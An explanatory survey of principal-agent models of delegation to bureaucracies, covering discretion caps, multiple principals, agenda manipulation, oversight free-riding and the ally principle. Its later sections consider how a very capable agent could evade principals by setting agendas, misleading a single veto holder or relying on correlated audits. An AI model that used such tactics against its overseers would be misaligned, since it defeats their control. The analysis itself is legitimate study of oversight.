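Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares taking an expert's advice with giving the expert a free hand. In this uniform case, the principal does better by giving the expert a free hand whenever the bias is small enough for advice to convey anything. Relying on advice removes the bias on average but loses most of the detail, which is worth more to the principal. At a bias of 0.3, the principal should refuse a free hand and gains nothing from the expert's advice, so only the cap helps.

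The less the principal knows, the more it loses by keeping the final decision. With uncertainty R = 3 and bias b = 1, the principal's loss is 1.75 if the agent only advises and 1 if the agent decides. With R = 30 and the same bias, the loss from advice rises to 20, while the loss from letting the agent decide is still 1. So limiting a far better-informed agent to advice isn't obviously the cautious choice. If the principal can neither check the advice nor trust it fully, most of what the agent knows doesn't inform the decision.

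This depends heavily on the adviser losing nothing by giving false advice and on nobody being able to check it. The penalties and rival informants that Lupia and McCubbins describe could make the advice much more accurate, at least when somebody can verify a report. An adviser that returns every month may also have a reputation to protect.

To benefit from delegation, the legislature must also credibly promise not to overrule the agency. Once the agency has published its limit, p = b − ω, a legislature that knows the agency's bias, b, can subtract it to find its own ideal policy, and then has every reason to overrule the agency. But an agency that expects this will change what it publishes, and the legislature will again receive unreliable advice.

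Here the slowness of American legislation is an advantage. If the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to reverse an agency, the agency can safely act on what it knows. The same requirement let the agency drift in the example with limits of 8, 10 and 12, and a legislature can't easily benefit from an agency's knowledge without also allowing such drift.

Congress uses a similar promise with its own committees. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel explained in a 1987 article why a chamber might agree to a closed rule, under which members vote on a committee's bill but can't amend it. If the chamber could rewrite every bill, the committee would have less reason to study the subject and to be candid about what it found. The closed rule lets the committee tilt the bill somewhat towards its own wishes, and the chamber gets a better-informed bill in return.

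In Niskanen's model, the bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that leaves the legislature with no net gain. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, much the same procedure can benefit both the committee and the chamber, because the committee's knowledge can improve the policy, whereas Niskanen's bureau used its knowledge only to set the price. Epstein and O'Halloran extend the argument to agencies, which have more reason than committees to become experts because their decisions take effect without a vote of the chamber.

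### When the gap becomes extreme

As with Gailmard's numbered states, a wider information gap strengthens the case for delegation if the bias stays fixed, but it also makes the cap almost worthless. With a bias of 1, the best cap reduces the principal's expected loss by 0.22 when R is 3, but by only about 0.02 when R is 30. The agent then has good reasons to use nearly the whole range, so the principal can rule out very little of it.

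But R measures the principal's ignorance, and a cleverer agent doesn't make the principal more ignorant. Legislators who were unsure whether the right limit was 5 or 20 are no less sure when a better toxicologist arrives. What the agent's skill changes is how much of the uncertainty it can remove. If it leaves a variance of s², a free hand costs b² + s². With R = 3 and b = 1, an agent that removes half the variance leaves the principal with an expected loss of 2.5, and one that removes all of it leaves a loss of 1. An agent a thousand times more capable also leaves a loss of 1. Once it knows the shock, the model has nothing more for its expertise to do. (Later models deal with knowledge too complicated to sum up in a single shock.)

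The small loss from full discretion also depends on the bias b staying fixed as R grows. If b is always half of R, the principal loses R²/4 under full discretion and R²/6 under the best cap. The loss under the cap is half what the principal would lose by deciding alone, for any R, but it still grows in proportion to R². The theory does not determine which of these cases applies to a very capable agent.

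The principal also may not know which case it is in. Suppose R is 30 and the legislature believes that b is 1. It sets a cap of 29 and expects to lose about 1. If b is actually 15, it loses about 184, still less than the 300 it would have lost by deciding alone. If b is 40, it loses about 862. A cap designed for an agent with similar aims gives the principal some protection if the agent's aims differ moderately from its own, but very little if they differ greatly.

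A legislature that doesn't know even which way the agent is biased can limit the agent on both sides. Suppose, again with R = 30, that the agent may move policy by up to 10 either way. A perfectly loyal agent would cut the expected loss from 300 to 89, while an agent that always moved policy the wrong way would raise it to 700. The legislature should allow this range only if it thinks the probability that the agent is loyal is more than about 65 per cent. If the agent may move policy by only 1 either way, the expected loss is 271 with a loyal agent and 331 with a disloyal one, and a 52 per cent probability of loyalty is enough. Narrow limits are reasonable when the agent's aims are unknown, but they give up most of what the agent could have contributed.

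All these limits apply to something the legislature can name and measure. Suppose the statute forbids any solvent limit below 8 micrograms and the agency wants 6. The agency sets the limit at 8 and tells water companies to stay 2 micrograms below it to allow for measurement error. The water ends up at 6, and the cap has had no effect. The legislature could have capped safety margins too if it had thought of them, but if the option gap is wide, the agent will have many similar workarounds. A judge could easily have struck down a limit of 6, but would find it much harder to say whether a margin of 2 was good laboratory practice or a way around the law.

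## Agents with many masters, 1989–2014

A judge deciding whether a safety margin of 2 evades the statute will probably ask what the legislature intended. But its several hundred members may have intended different things, and the president who signed the bill may have wanted something else. Models of discretion usually avoid this problem by treating the principal as one person with one ideal policy. From the late 1980s, political scientists increasingly studied what an agent can do when its principals disagree.

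### Collective and multiple principals

A collective principal is several people who must reach one joint decision before they can instruct or sanction the agent. An electorate is a collective principal, because no voter can dismiss a member of parliament alone. So is a legislature when it acts by voting. Multiple principals are separate authorities, each of which can instruct or sanction the same agent on its own. Most American agencies have multiple principals, since the president can usually dismiss the head of an agency without asking Congress, and Congress can refuse the agency money without asking the president. (If the agency relied on an AI system, the system's developer would be a further principal of that system.)

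An agent may get no instructions at all when the members of a collective principal disagree. If it has multiple principals and they disagree, it may get contradictory instructions and can follow the ones it prefers.

*Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney 2006) applies alternative models of the principal to development aid. The World Bank is a useful case because nearly all the world's governments own it together. Their representatives on its board vote on loans, with more votes for larger shareholders, so for most purposes the members are a collective principal. In 1989 the US Congress barred the American representative from voting for any loan with large environmental effects unless an assessment had been available for 120 days. The law bound only that representative, and the other members could still approve the loan.

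In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues recall the 1999 Seattle protests, where a common complaint was that the World Bank and similar bodies had become "runaway" bureaucracies. Critics of the Federal Trade Commission had used the same word twenty years earlier. In *Delegation to International Organizations*, Nielson and Tierney (2003) offered a model meant to explain why such bodies drift from their members' wishes and how the members can change them. At the World Bank, a long chain of delegation runs from voters to governments, then to the board, and then to the staff who prepare the loans.

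To test the model, Nielson and Tierney compared several reforms of the Bank with its lending from 1980 to 2000. They concluded that the Bank's members could change what it lent for once they agreed on reasonably strong reforms. This is evidence against the view that the Bank had escaped its members' control, but governments, journalists and the Bank's staff all became more interested in the environment over those years, so lending might have changed anyway. A loan's official purpose is also weak evidence of whether it saved any forest.

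Gutner (2005), in *World Bank Environmental Reform*, thought the principal-agent approach promising, but she questioned how new this model was and criticised the study's methods and data. Nielson and Tierney (2005) replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*. A later study by Lyne and colleagues examined social lending, such as loans for schools and clinics, and the coalitions of members that control several development banks. Studying coalitions makes sense because even the largest shareholder needs allies to win a vote.

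### Policies that nobody can overturn

Suppose an agency sets the yearly catch of a fish, in thousands of tonnes. The House of Representatives wants 2, the Senate wants 4, the president wants 7 and the agency wants 9. Only a new law can overturn the agency's decision, and all three must agree to it. (This invented example ignores Congress's power to override a president's veto.)

If the agency sets the catch at 9, all three principals would rather have 7, so they can agree to change it. If it sets the catch at 7, the president refuses any change, so the policy stays. Any other figure from 2 to 7 would also stay, because moving it in either direction makes at least one principal worse off. These figures form the region of disagreement, the set of policies that the principals can't agree to overturn. The agency can have any policy in the region, and it picks 7 because that is closest to 9.

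If the three decide by majority instead, the House and Senate outvote the president and reduce the catch to 4. It then stays at 4, because two of the three oppose any increase and two oppose any cut.

The table shows the results for agencies with different aims. The last column supposes that a new president wants 5 instead of 7.

| Agency wants | Majority decides | All three must agree | All three must agree, new president |
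| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The agency that wants 9 responds most to the change of president, even though it disagrees with its principals most, while the one that wants 3 doesn't respond at all. A study like Weingast and Moran's, which looked for changes in an agency's work when its overseers changed, would find strong political control over the first and none over the second. It would also find no change if the Senate's figure moved from 4 to 6, because the Senate isn't at either end of the region. So there may be no general answer to who controls an agency. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott 1996) therefore puts presidential power, congressional dominance, legal constraints and bureaucratic autonomy into a single model.

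The region gets wider if overturning a decision takes effort. Suppose the president would support a new law only if it brought the catch more than 1 closer to what he wants. The agency can then set the catch at 8, because even a law that gave him exactly what he wants would bring it only 1 closer.

*A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion* (Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast, 1989) adds the stage at which politicians choose the agent. In the simplest form of its model, only bureaucrats actively make policy, yet the policy depends entirely on what elected officials want. In the fishing example, the president nominates the agency's director and the Senate must confirm her. They might settle on someone who wants a catch of 5. She sets the catch at 5 without instructions, and nobody intervenes because she is carrying out the bargain that got her appointed.

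But if she hid her views and really wants 7, she can choose 7, and the president will defend her. Calvert and colleagues distinguish an agency's authority to make decisions from its discretion, by which they mean roughly how far it departs from what the politicians expected when they made the bargain. This is closer to drift than to discretion in the usual sense. The right to overturn decisions does not prevent a departure from 5 to 7. Inside the region, the principals are protected only if they chose the right person or wrote narrower limits into the law.

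### Majorities that go in circles

Majority rule looks like the better protection in the fishing example because it produces 4 whatever the agency wants. That result depends on having only one issue to decide.

In the solvent example, suppose a committee must set a limit, in micrograms per litre, and a grant to help water companies buy filters. Adams wants a limit of 5 and a grant of $10 million. Baker wants 11 and $10 million, and Cole wants 5 and $70 million. Each cares as much about $10 million as about 1 microgram, and votes for whichever package is closer to their own. The committee starts with a limit of 7 and a grant of $30 million, a reasonable compromise. The agency wants to ban the solvent, so it drafts three bills and persuades the chairman to hold three votes in a particular order.

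| Package | Distance from Adams | Distance from Baker | Distance from Cole | Who prefers it to the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit 7, grant $30m (existing policy) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| Limit 7, no grant | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | Adams and Baker |
| Limit 11, grant $50m | 7.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | Baker and Cole |
| Limit 0, grant $50m | 6.4 | 11.7 | 5.4 | Adams and Cole |

The agency gets its ban after three votes, each of which a majority freely supported. All three members are now worse off than under the original compromise and would vote unanimously to return to it, which would complete a cycle. The agency keeps its ban only if the voting stops before anyone proposes going back.

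Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this kind of result is normal. When there are two or more dimensions and members vote for the option closer to their own position, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other, unless the members' positions balance around a single point, which is unusual. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore, in theory, get almost any outcome.

Real legislatures don't swing between policies like this, and the theory suggests several reasons why. One is that members can look ahead. If Baker knows the third vote will lead to a ban, he will oppose the bill with the limit of 11, and the committee will keep the limit of 7 with no grant. The agency's scheme works best when members don't know which bills are coming.

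Rules also restrict what members can propose. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, the best-known reply to results like McKelvey's is the "structure-induced equilibrium", which Kenneth Shepsle introduced in 1979 in work on the House. The idea is that the House rarely decides by anything like pure majority rule on the floor. If the committee must vote on the limit and the grant separately, for instance, it chooses a limit of 5 and a grant of $10 million. No majority wants to change either figure by itself, so the agency can't start the cycle.

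Requiring unanimity would also have prevented the ban. The existing limit of 7 with a grant of $30 million is in the region of disagreement, where any change would take at least one of the three members further from the package they want. That member would veto the change, so none of the agency's bills could pass. Vetoes protect the principals better than majority rule here, where the agency controls the order of votes, although they protected them worse in the fishing example.

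There is some evidence that agendas have this much influence in practice. In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott designed the agenda for a flying club that was choosing new aircraft, and the club chose the fleet they had aimed for. But this was only one club, and its members had little reason to suspect the agenda, whereas legislators argue about agendas constantly.

### Why nobody pays for oversight

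Principals who agree completely may still fail to supervise their agent. Suppose five committees each gain 2 if someone monitors an agency, and monitoring costs 3. The total gain is 10, but a committee that monitors alone loses 1, so each waits for another to do it and nobody does. All five would gain if they could agree to contribute 0.6 each.

Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) studies this problem with two principals, both legislative committees, that want the same project done cheaply. They see its total cost but can't tell how much of it the agency could have avoided. Either can pay for an audit, which reveals the avoidable cost with probability π. Both learn the result, since committees watch one another's hearings. Each then decides how to reward or punish the agency. They share one budget, but each can praise or humiliate officials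 on its own.

If the audit fails, the principals still do worse afterward than a single principal would. A principal that can't tell an expensive project from a lazy agency has to let an efficient agency keep some extra money or goodwill, because the agency could otherwise pretend that its project was expensive. To limit how much it gives up, the principal asks for less effort on projects that look expensive. When there are two principals, each asks for less without counting the harm to the other. In a simple numerical example, an agency that would make an effort of 1 for fully informed principals makes 0.8 for one uninformed principal but only 0.6 for two. If the audit succeeds, the loss disappears and effort returns to 1.

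Suppose knowing the truth is worth 10 to each of two principals. A perfect audit that costs 15 is worth 20 to them together, but neither will buy it alone. If it cost 8, one of them would buy it and the other would benefit without paying. If it cost 25, it wouldn't be worth buying. Free-riding therefore prevents a worthwhile audit only when the cost is between 10 and 20, and Gailmard doesn't claim that legislatures always oversee too little.

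Better audits can leave the principals worse off. To illustrate with Gailmard's formulas, suppose each audit costs 2 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If one principal audits, a second audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 70 to 91 per cent, which is worth 2.1 to the principal who buys it. Both therefore audit, and their combined gain after costs is 14.2. If audits succeed 75 per cent of the time instead, a second audit is worth only about 1.9, so only one principal buys one. The chance of learning the truth falls to 75 per cent, and the combined gain falls to 13. Audits would have to succeed about 81 per cent of the time for the principals to recover this loss.

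Creating special oversight committees doesn't necessarily help either. Such committees care more about oversight, but this also increases the uncompensated benefit that each one's monitoring gives the others. Publicity is more promising because it goes only to the committee that does the monitoring. If monitoring also brought one of the five committees favourable news coverage worth 1.5, that committee would gain 3.5 at a cost of 3, so it would monitor. But the coverage rewards it for finding something that looks scandalous, which may not be the agency's most serious mistake.

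### What federal officials reported

The 9/11 Commission recommended that each chamber of Congress give one committee responsibility for homeland security. Congress instead left 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing the new Department of Homeland Security. Many committees might overwhelm an agency with demands, or they might obstruct each other and leave the president in charge of it.

Clinton, Lewis and Selin's *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014) surveyed federal executives and programme managers in 2007 and 2008. Of the 6,690 approached, 2,225, from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least some questions. Officials rated how much influence congressional committees and the White House had over their agency's policy, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency, choosing from none, 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to 9 or more. The researchers subtracted Congress's rating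 from the White House's to get a scale from −4 to +4.

The White House had more influence relative to Congress where more committees were involved. Its advantage was 0.22 higher, nearly a third of a standard deviation, for each step up in the banded number of committees, such as from 1–2 to 3–4. The difference between no committees and 9 or more is equivalent to Congress falling from "a good bit" of influence to "some" while the president's influence stays the same. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11. It controls for the agency's ideology, the number of policy areas it covers and its importance to President Bush's agenda.

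The relationship also appeared among officials within the same agency, but was weaker, at 0.07 to 0.09 per band. This helps rule out the explanation that agencies with many committees differ from the rest in other ways. But each official reported both the number of committees and how influential they were, and someone who deals with seven committees may feel that none matters much. Clinton and colleagues argue that these perceptions are still informative, because officials who think Congress is influential probably act accordingly.

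The researchers also checked whether presidential influence had attracted the committees, instead of the committees weakening Congress. Officials who reported growing White House involvement didn't report more committees, and committee jurisdictions change slowly. Agencies that mattered to Bush's agenda did have more committees, but the main estimates already account for that.

The result could arise because committees disagree about what they want, or because they agree but still fail to act together. In 25 of the 30 agencies with enough data, the typical member of at least one committee was to the left of the agency's career officials, and the typical member of at least one other was to the right. Almost any attempt to move these agencies' policy would therefore have met opposition in Congress. The researchers found no separate effect from how widely the committees' views varied, but the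 number of committees still mattered. That fits Gailmard's argument that principals can lose control even when they agree, though the data are too limited to settle the question.

The study covers one Congress, in which Democrats faced a Republican president in his second term. It also compares Congress's influence only with that of the White House. If the president gained whatever influence Congress lost, the agencies may have been no freer than before. Feinstein, who found that problems recurred less often after hearings, similarly thinks that Congress is badly designed for oversight but that its oversight still has a significant effect.

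Congress has trouble even finding out which of its committees oversee which agencies. In 1993 one committee investigated the question, partly by telephoning agency officials to ask. It considered matching committees to agencies but decided against it, arguing that the executive branch should reorganise itself first.

### An agent that knows every position

An ordinary agency has to guess what its principals will tolerate. In the fishing example, suppose it knows only that the president's preferred catch is somewhere between 6 and 8, with every value equally likely. If the agency sets the catch higher than he prefers, the other principals will cut it as far as he will let them. A catch of 8 when he wants 7 could end up at 6, because he is as happy with 6 as with 8. The agency does best by choosing 7, and the catch averages 6.5. An agency that knew his preferred catch would match it every time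 and average 7.

So an agent with exact knowledge can use the whole region of disagreement, but it gains only 0.5 from the better information. Most of its power comes from the width of the region, which an ordinary agency can exploit almost as well. Principals worried about a very capable agent would therefore gain more by narrowing their differences than by hiding them.

Exact knowledge matters far more to an agent that sets the agenda. The agency's ban on the solvent depended on Baker's preferring one package to another by 4.0 to 4.1. If Baker had actually wanted a limit of 10 instead of 11, he would have voted against the second bill, and the agency would have been left with a limit of 7 and no grant. Under McKelvey's theorem, a path to the agent's favourite policy nearly always exists, but the agent must know every voter's preferences accurately to find it. With hundreds of legislators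 and dozens of issues, no human official could draw up such an agenda reliably. An agent that predicted votes much better than anyone else might be able to, and simple rules such as voting on one issue at a time would then be more valuable than they are now.

An evaluation gap widens the region further. The president objects to a catch of 9 only if he knows it is 9. If the agency counts so much of the catch as accidental that he believes the real figure is 7, he will block any cut, even if the House and Senate know the truth. When every principal has a veto, an agent can protect a policy by misleading just one of them, whereas under majority rule it would have to mislead two of the three.

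### Rival principals as rival sources

Having several principals does have a large advantage, because each may learn something the others miss. Clinton and colleagues describe an older argument, from research on redundancy, that overlapping committees can catch more wrongdoing and discover better ways of doing things, provided they work independently and not at cross-purposes. Each of Gailmard's two audits, for example, succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 per cent.

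Disagreement can make principals more useful to each other as sources. In the fishing example, the president has no reason to look closely at a catch of 7, while the House has a strong reason to. The agency also has to explain its actions to both, and if it tells the House that stocks are low and the president that they are high, their staffs may discover the discrepancy by talking to each other. Lupia and McCubbins ranked American legislators above British ones for much the same reason. A single principal would be harder for the agent to divide, but it would have nobody to correct it if the agent misled it.

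These benefits don't disappear at once when the agent knows far more than everyone else. Suppose each audit has only a 2 per cent chance of finding the truth. Fifty independent audits would still have about a 64 per cent chance. But free-riding becomes much worse. If the truth is worth 10 to each of fifty principals, the first audit is worth 0.2 to whoever buys it and 10 to all of them together. If it costs 1, nobody would buy it, although it is worth ten times that to the group. A legislature could solve this by paying for the audits out of taxes.

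Fifty audits are worth this much only if they fail for different reasons. If all fifty committees hire auditors who trained in the same place and use the same methods, a mistake that one auditor misses will probably be missed by the others too. Fifty such audits might have little more than the original 2 per cent chance of success, but a committee that heard fifty clean reports could easily mistake them for strong evidence that nothing was wrong.

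## When the most like-minded agent is not the best choice, 2001–2012

A legislature that can't rely on audits has a strong reason to appoint someone who needs few of them. The ally principle is the claim that a principal does best to delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own, and to give closer agents more discretion. Jo (2010) points out in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that this depends on the candidates differing only in their preferences, which is seldom true of real candidates.

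### The proof and what it assumes

Suppose a candidate with bias b in the spatial model studies the shock but still misjudges it by an error that averages zero and has standard deviation s. She picks the policy that she expects to produce b, so the outcome is b plus her error, and the principal's average loss is:

expected loss = b² + s²

If every candidate has the same s, they differ only in b², so the closest candidate is the best choice. This is still true with a cap on discretion, because the loss under the best cap also rises with b until delegation stops being worthwhile.

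According to Jo, two papers found that the principle of choosing the most like-minded agent holds when agents are fully informed, but can fail when they aren't or when some are more capable than others. The papers are *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, 2000), the working-paper version of a survey published in 2001, and *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004).

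Incomplete knowledge does no harm in the formula above because the error is the same size whatever policy the agent picks. Bendor and Meirowitz found that surprisingly many results about delegation depend on this assumption of fixed uncertainty, and surprisingly few depend on the principal's dislike of risk.

A hypothetical choice between two water filters shows why fixed uncertainty matters. The old filter leaves the harm from the solvent exactly 2 units above what the legislature wants. The new one achieves what the legislature wants two times in three and otherwise misses by 5, in either direction. If the legislature's loss is the square of the miss, its expected loss is 4 with the old filter and about 8.3 with the new one, so it would keep the old one. One official wants the same outcome as the legislature but thinks a miss of 5 is only five times as bad as a miss of 1, so she buys the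 new filter. Another official would like the harm to be 1 unit higher than the legislature would, but he shares its fear of large misses and keeps the old one. The legislature should appoint him, even though his ideal outcome is further from its own than hers is.

### Skill against loyalty

Unequal skill is the most important reason the ally principle fails. Suppose an ally has a bias of 0.5 and a remaining ignorance of s = 2, while a stranger has a bias of 1.5 and s = 0.5. The principal's loss, which is the bias squared plus s squared, is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 with the ally and 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 with the stranger.

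If each candidate's error is always exactly s, up or down, the ally produces outcomes of 2.5 or −1.5, and the stranger produces 2 or 1. The stranger's outcomes are always above 0, but never as far from it as the ally's worst outcome. The stranger would be the better choice even if losses weren't squared, because the average distance from 0 is 1.5 with the stranger and 2 with the ally.

A principal should accept a more biased agent if the increase in b² is smaller than the decrease in s². An unbiased official with s = 2 is therefore as good for the principal as an all-knowing one with a bias of 2.

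How much skill matters also depends on how hard the job is. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes Bendor and Meirowitz's model, in which an agent learns the state of the world with probability q and otherwise knows only what the principal knows. With squared losses, the principal then loses b² + (1 − q)σ², where σ² is the variance of the shock. The table uses invented values for an easy job, with σ² = 1, and a hard one, with σ² = 9.

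| Who decides | Bias | Chance of knowing the shock | Loss in the easy job | Loss in the hard job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | 0 | 0% | 1 | 9 |
| Ally | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| Stranger | 1.5 | 90% | 2.35 | 3.15 |

The ally is the better choice until the variance reaches 5. In the easy job, the stranger is worse than no delegation at all.

Lindsey Gailmard (2023) argues that American presidents choose the appointees who manage career civil servants mainly for their management skills, which matches the table's recommendation for a hard job. But Hurricane Katrina drew attention in 2005 to political appointees who didn't seem to know their jobs, and Anesi and Seidmann cite two studies suggesting that political appointees are less competent on average than career officials. A president might knowingly accept less competence in exchange for loyalty, so this evidence doesn't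 show that the appointments were mistakes.

### Agents that have to be persuaded to learn

In the table, each candidate's skill is fixed. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why an official would acquire it. In their model, zealots care about policy and slackers care only about material rewards, but the legislature can't tell which officials are which. Expertise takes effort to acquire and is worth little outside the agency. Private employers pay more, and the legislature can't pay extra for expertise.

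An expert slacker would be close to a perfect ally, because she has no agenda of her own and would carry out the legislature's wishes. But slackers never become experts, since learning takes effort and they would get nothing in return. A zealot may be willing to learn if she can use her knowledge to get the policy she wants. The legislature therefore has to give her discretion, which she will use partly for her own ends.

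A zealot also needs to expect to keep her job before she will invest in expertise. Ignore her pay and what her successor would do, and suppose the shock is always 3 units, up or down. If she has discretion over policy, knowing the direction lets her avoid missing her target by 3 each year. If she dislikes the effort of learning as much as a miss of 5, she will learn for a two-year post but not for a one-year post. In this model, job security is part of what makes civil servants competent, though reformers often blame it for making them lazy.

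Gailmard and Patty find that either officials learn nothing and act as clerks, or the zealots become experts and pull policy towards their own views. Experts are neutral only if the zealots want exactly what the legislature wants. A more extreme zealot can be easier to motivate, because she has more to lose if someone with less discretion takes over. The legislature might therefore get substantial expertise from her but none from a moderate whose views it prefers.

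The result depends heavily on the legislature being unable to reward expertise directly. If it could pay a large enough bonus for passing an examination in toxicology, slackers would study too. And if learning took no effort, the legislature would not need to offer agents control over policy to get them to learn.

### A loyal head with disloyal staff

Principals usually delegate to an organisation, not to one person. In Jo's model, an agency has a politically appointed head and a subordinate, who stands for the career staff. The subordinate drafts a policy, and the head can accept it or replace it at a cost. Both are fully informed, so skill cannot explain any failure of the ally principle here.

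In the solvent example, the legislature wants a limit of 10 micrograms per litre and the career staff want 6. Suppose overruling the staff is enough trouble that the head accepts any limit within 2 micrograms per litre of the one she wants. The staff will propose the limit closest to 6 that she won't overrule.

| Head wants | Staff propose | Distance from what the legislature wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
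| 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 12 | 2 |

The legislature gets a limit of 8 from a head who agrees with it completely, but exactly the limit it wants from one who is too lenient. Jo calls this an "overshooting effect". The legislature also benefits from the head's limited control, since a head who wanted 12 and could freely overrule the staff would set 12.

The legislature can overshoot by the right amount only if it knows what the staff want and how much the head will tolerate. If the head who wants 12 will accept only limits within 0.5 of 12, the result is 11.5. The legislature would have done better with a true ally, who would have produced 9.5.

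The head may not matter at all if she finds larger changes to the draft harder to make. Suppose she wants 10 and dislikes changing the draft as much as she dislikes missing her own ideal, with both dislikes growing as the square of the distance. She will then choose the midpoint between the draft and 10. Staff who want 6 can propose 2, and she will raise it to 6. In that case, the legislature should look for allies among the staff and needn't care who the head is.

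Researchers have mostly tested the ally principle by asking whether legislatures delegate less under divided government. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress does, but Craig Volden found no such link in state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996. Jo thinks we should expect mixed results, since a president whose views are further from those of Congress may offset the views of the career staff. This explanation is reasonable, but it could fit almost any pattern unless somebody measures what the staff want.

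### When an amateur beats an expert

Skill itself can be a disadvantage. Anesi and Seidmann study a principal who gives the agent a list of permitted decisions when the number of possible states is finite. For example, suppose the right grant to a water company is 0, 1, 2 or 3 million dollars, each equally likely, and the agency always wants to give 1.2 million more than the right amount.

By their formula, the best list to give an agency that knows the right amount is 0.6, 1.8 or 2.6 million. Leaving gaps in the list can lower the grant. When the right grant is 0, the agency wants 1.2 million and is indifferent between 0.6 and 1.8, so it is willing to take 0.6. If the list also included 1.2, the agency would take that instead.

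Now suppose an amateur agency can't tell whether the right grant is 0 or 1 million but recognises the other two cases. The legislature can offer it only 0.8 or 2.6 million. When the right grant is 0 or 1 million, the amateur wants 1.7 million on average. That is equally far from 0.8 and 2.6 million, so it is willing to take 0.8 million.

| Right grant | Expert gives | Squared miss | Amateur gives | Squared miss |
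| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.38 | | 0.30 |

An expert agency with the amateur's list would do much worse. Whenever it saw that the right grant was 1 million, it would want 2.2 million and choose 2.6 million. The amateur can't take advantage in this way because it doesn't know when the right grant is 1 million.

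In this example, some amateur beats the expert whenever the bias is between about 0.9 and 2 million. Anesi and Seidmann show that the same thing can happen with infinitely many states, so the result doesn't depend on having only a few. But it requires the right sort of amateur, and the legislature has to know exactly what that amateur can't distinguish. The legislature can't rely on the agent's own word for this, because an expert would gain by pretending to be that amateur.

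The ally principle partly survives in their model. Among equally expert agents, the principal still does best to appoint the least biased one, but a slightly less biased agent doesn't necessarily get more discretion. If the bias rises from 1.2 to 1.3 million, the best list still has three options, which move up from 0.6, 1.8 and 2.6 to 0.65, 1.95 and 2.65. Once the bias passes 1.5 million, the list shrinks to two options.

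### Appointing someone who disagrees on purpose

A principal may also want an agent with different preferences because it doesn't trust its own future decisions. Bendor and colleagues cite Kenneth Rogoff's analysis of the classic case, a central bank, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985).

A government dislikes inflation but would like more jobs. Unexpected inflation can create jobs because wages take time to catch up. Workers know the government will be tempted to inflate, so they ask for higher wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government would do better if it could credibly promise not to inflate, but it can't, because it would want to break the promise once wages were set.

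Rogoff's solution was to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the government does. In a simple version of the model:

output = inflation − expected inflation − shock

loss = inflation² + w × (output − 2)²

Here w is the weight on output and jobs. Suppose the government's w is 1, and the shock is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The banker sets inflation after seeing the shock, but workers form their expectations before it. The last column measures the result by the government's preferences, not the banker's.

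| Banker's weight on output | Inflation that workers expect | Government's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 22.2 |
| 1 (same as the government) | 2 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |

The government's loss is 10 with a banker who shares its preferences and 6.9 with one who cares a third as much about output. The loss is higher than 6.9 with a banker who ignores output, because he does nothing to soften a slump. So the best banker cares about output, but less than the government does.

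Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, drew a more general distinction in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). When a principal delegates to save time or to use an agent's knowledge, the usual theory of control applies. When it delegates to make its commitments credible, the agent resembles a trustee, whom the principal shouldn't be able to instruct, and appointing an ally would defeat the purpose. This fiduciary logic is persuasive for central banks, because anyone can look up the inflation rate, but it is a much riskier reason to give up control over an agent whose results the principal can't judge.

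A principal that deals with the same agents year after year may have another reason to support an opponent. Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024), in *Embracing the Enemy*, consider a principal, such as a centrist party, that can influence but not decide which of two agents, a friend or an enemy, holds power. At first, the principal should back its friend and try to keep the enemy out. Once the enemy gets into power anyway, the principal should back him from then on in return for moderation.

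To illustrate their set-up, suppose the friend wants exactly what the principal wants, the enemy wants a policy 1 unit away, and whoever has the principal's support holds power three years in four. If the principal always backs its friend, the enemy sets his preferred policy one year in four, so policy is on average 0.25 units from what the principal wants. Suppose also that the enemy values a year in office as much as half a unit of policy, and discounts each following year by 10 per cent. He will move policy about 0.87 units towards the principal's preference to keep its support. If the principal backs him, he rules three years in four, but the average distance falls to about 0.10.

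The bargain works only if the enemy believes that the principal will keep supporting him, and a principal that agrees completely with its friend will be tempted to break the deal. No such bargain is possible if the enemy doesn't value office enough.

### When every candidate knows everything

If every candidate is so expert that s is 0, the loss is b² and the ally principle holds again. The stranger's bias of 1.5 now produces a loss of 2.25, nine times the ally's 0.25. The principal has no amateurs to prefer and does not have to offer discretion to get an agent to learn. The reasons for choosing an agency head or central banker with different preferences still apply, because neither depended on a difference in skill.

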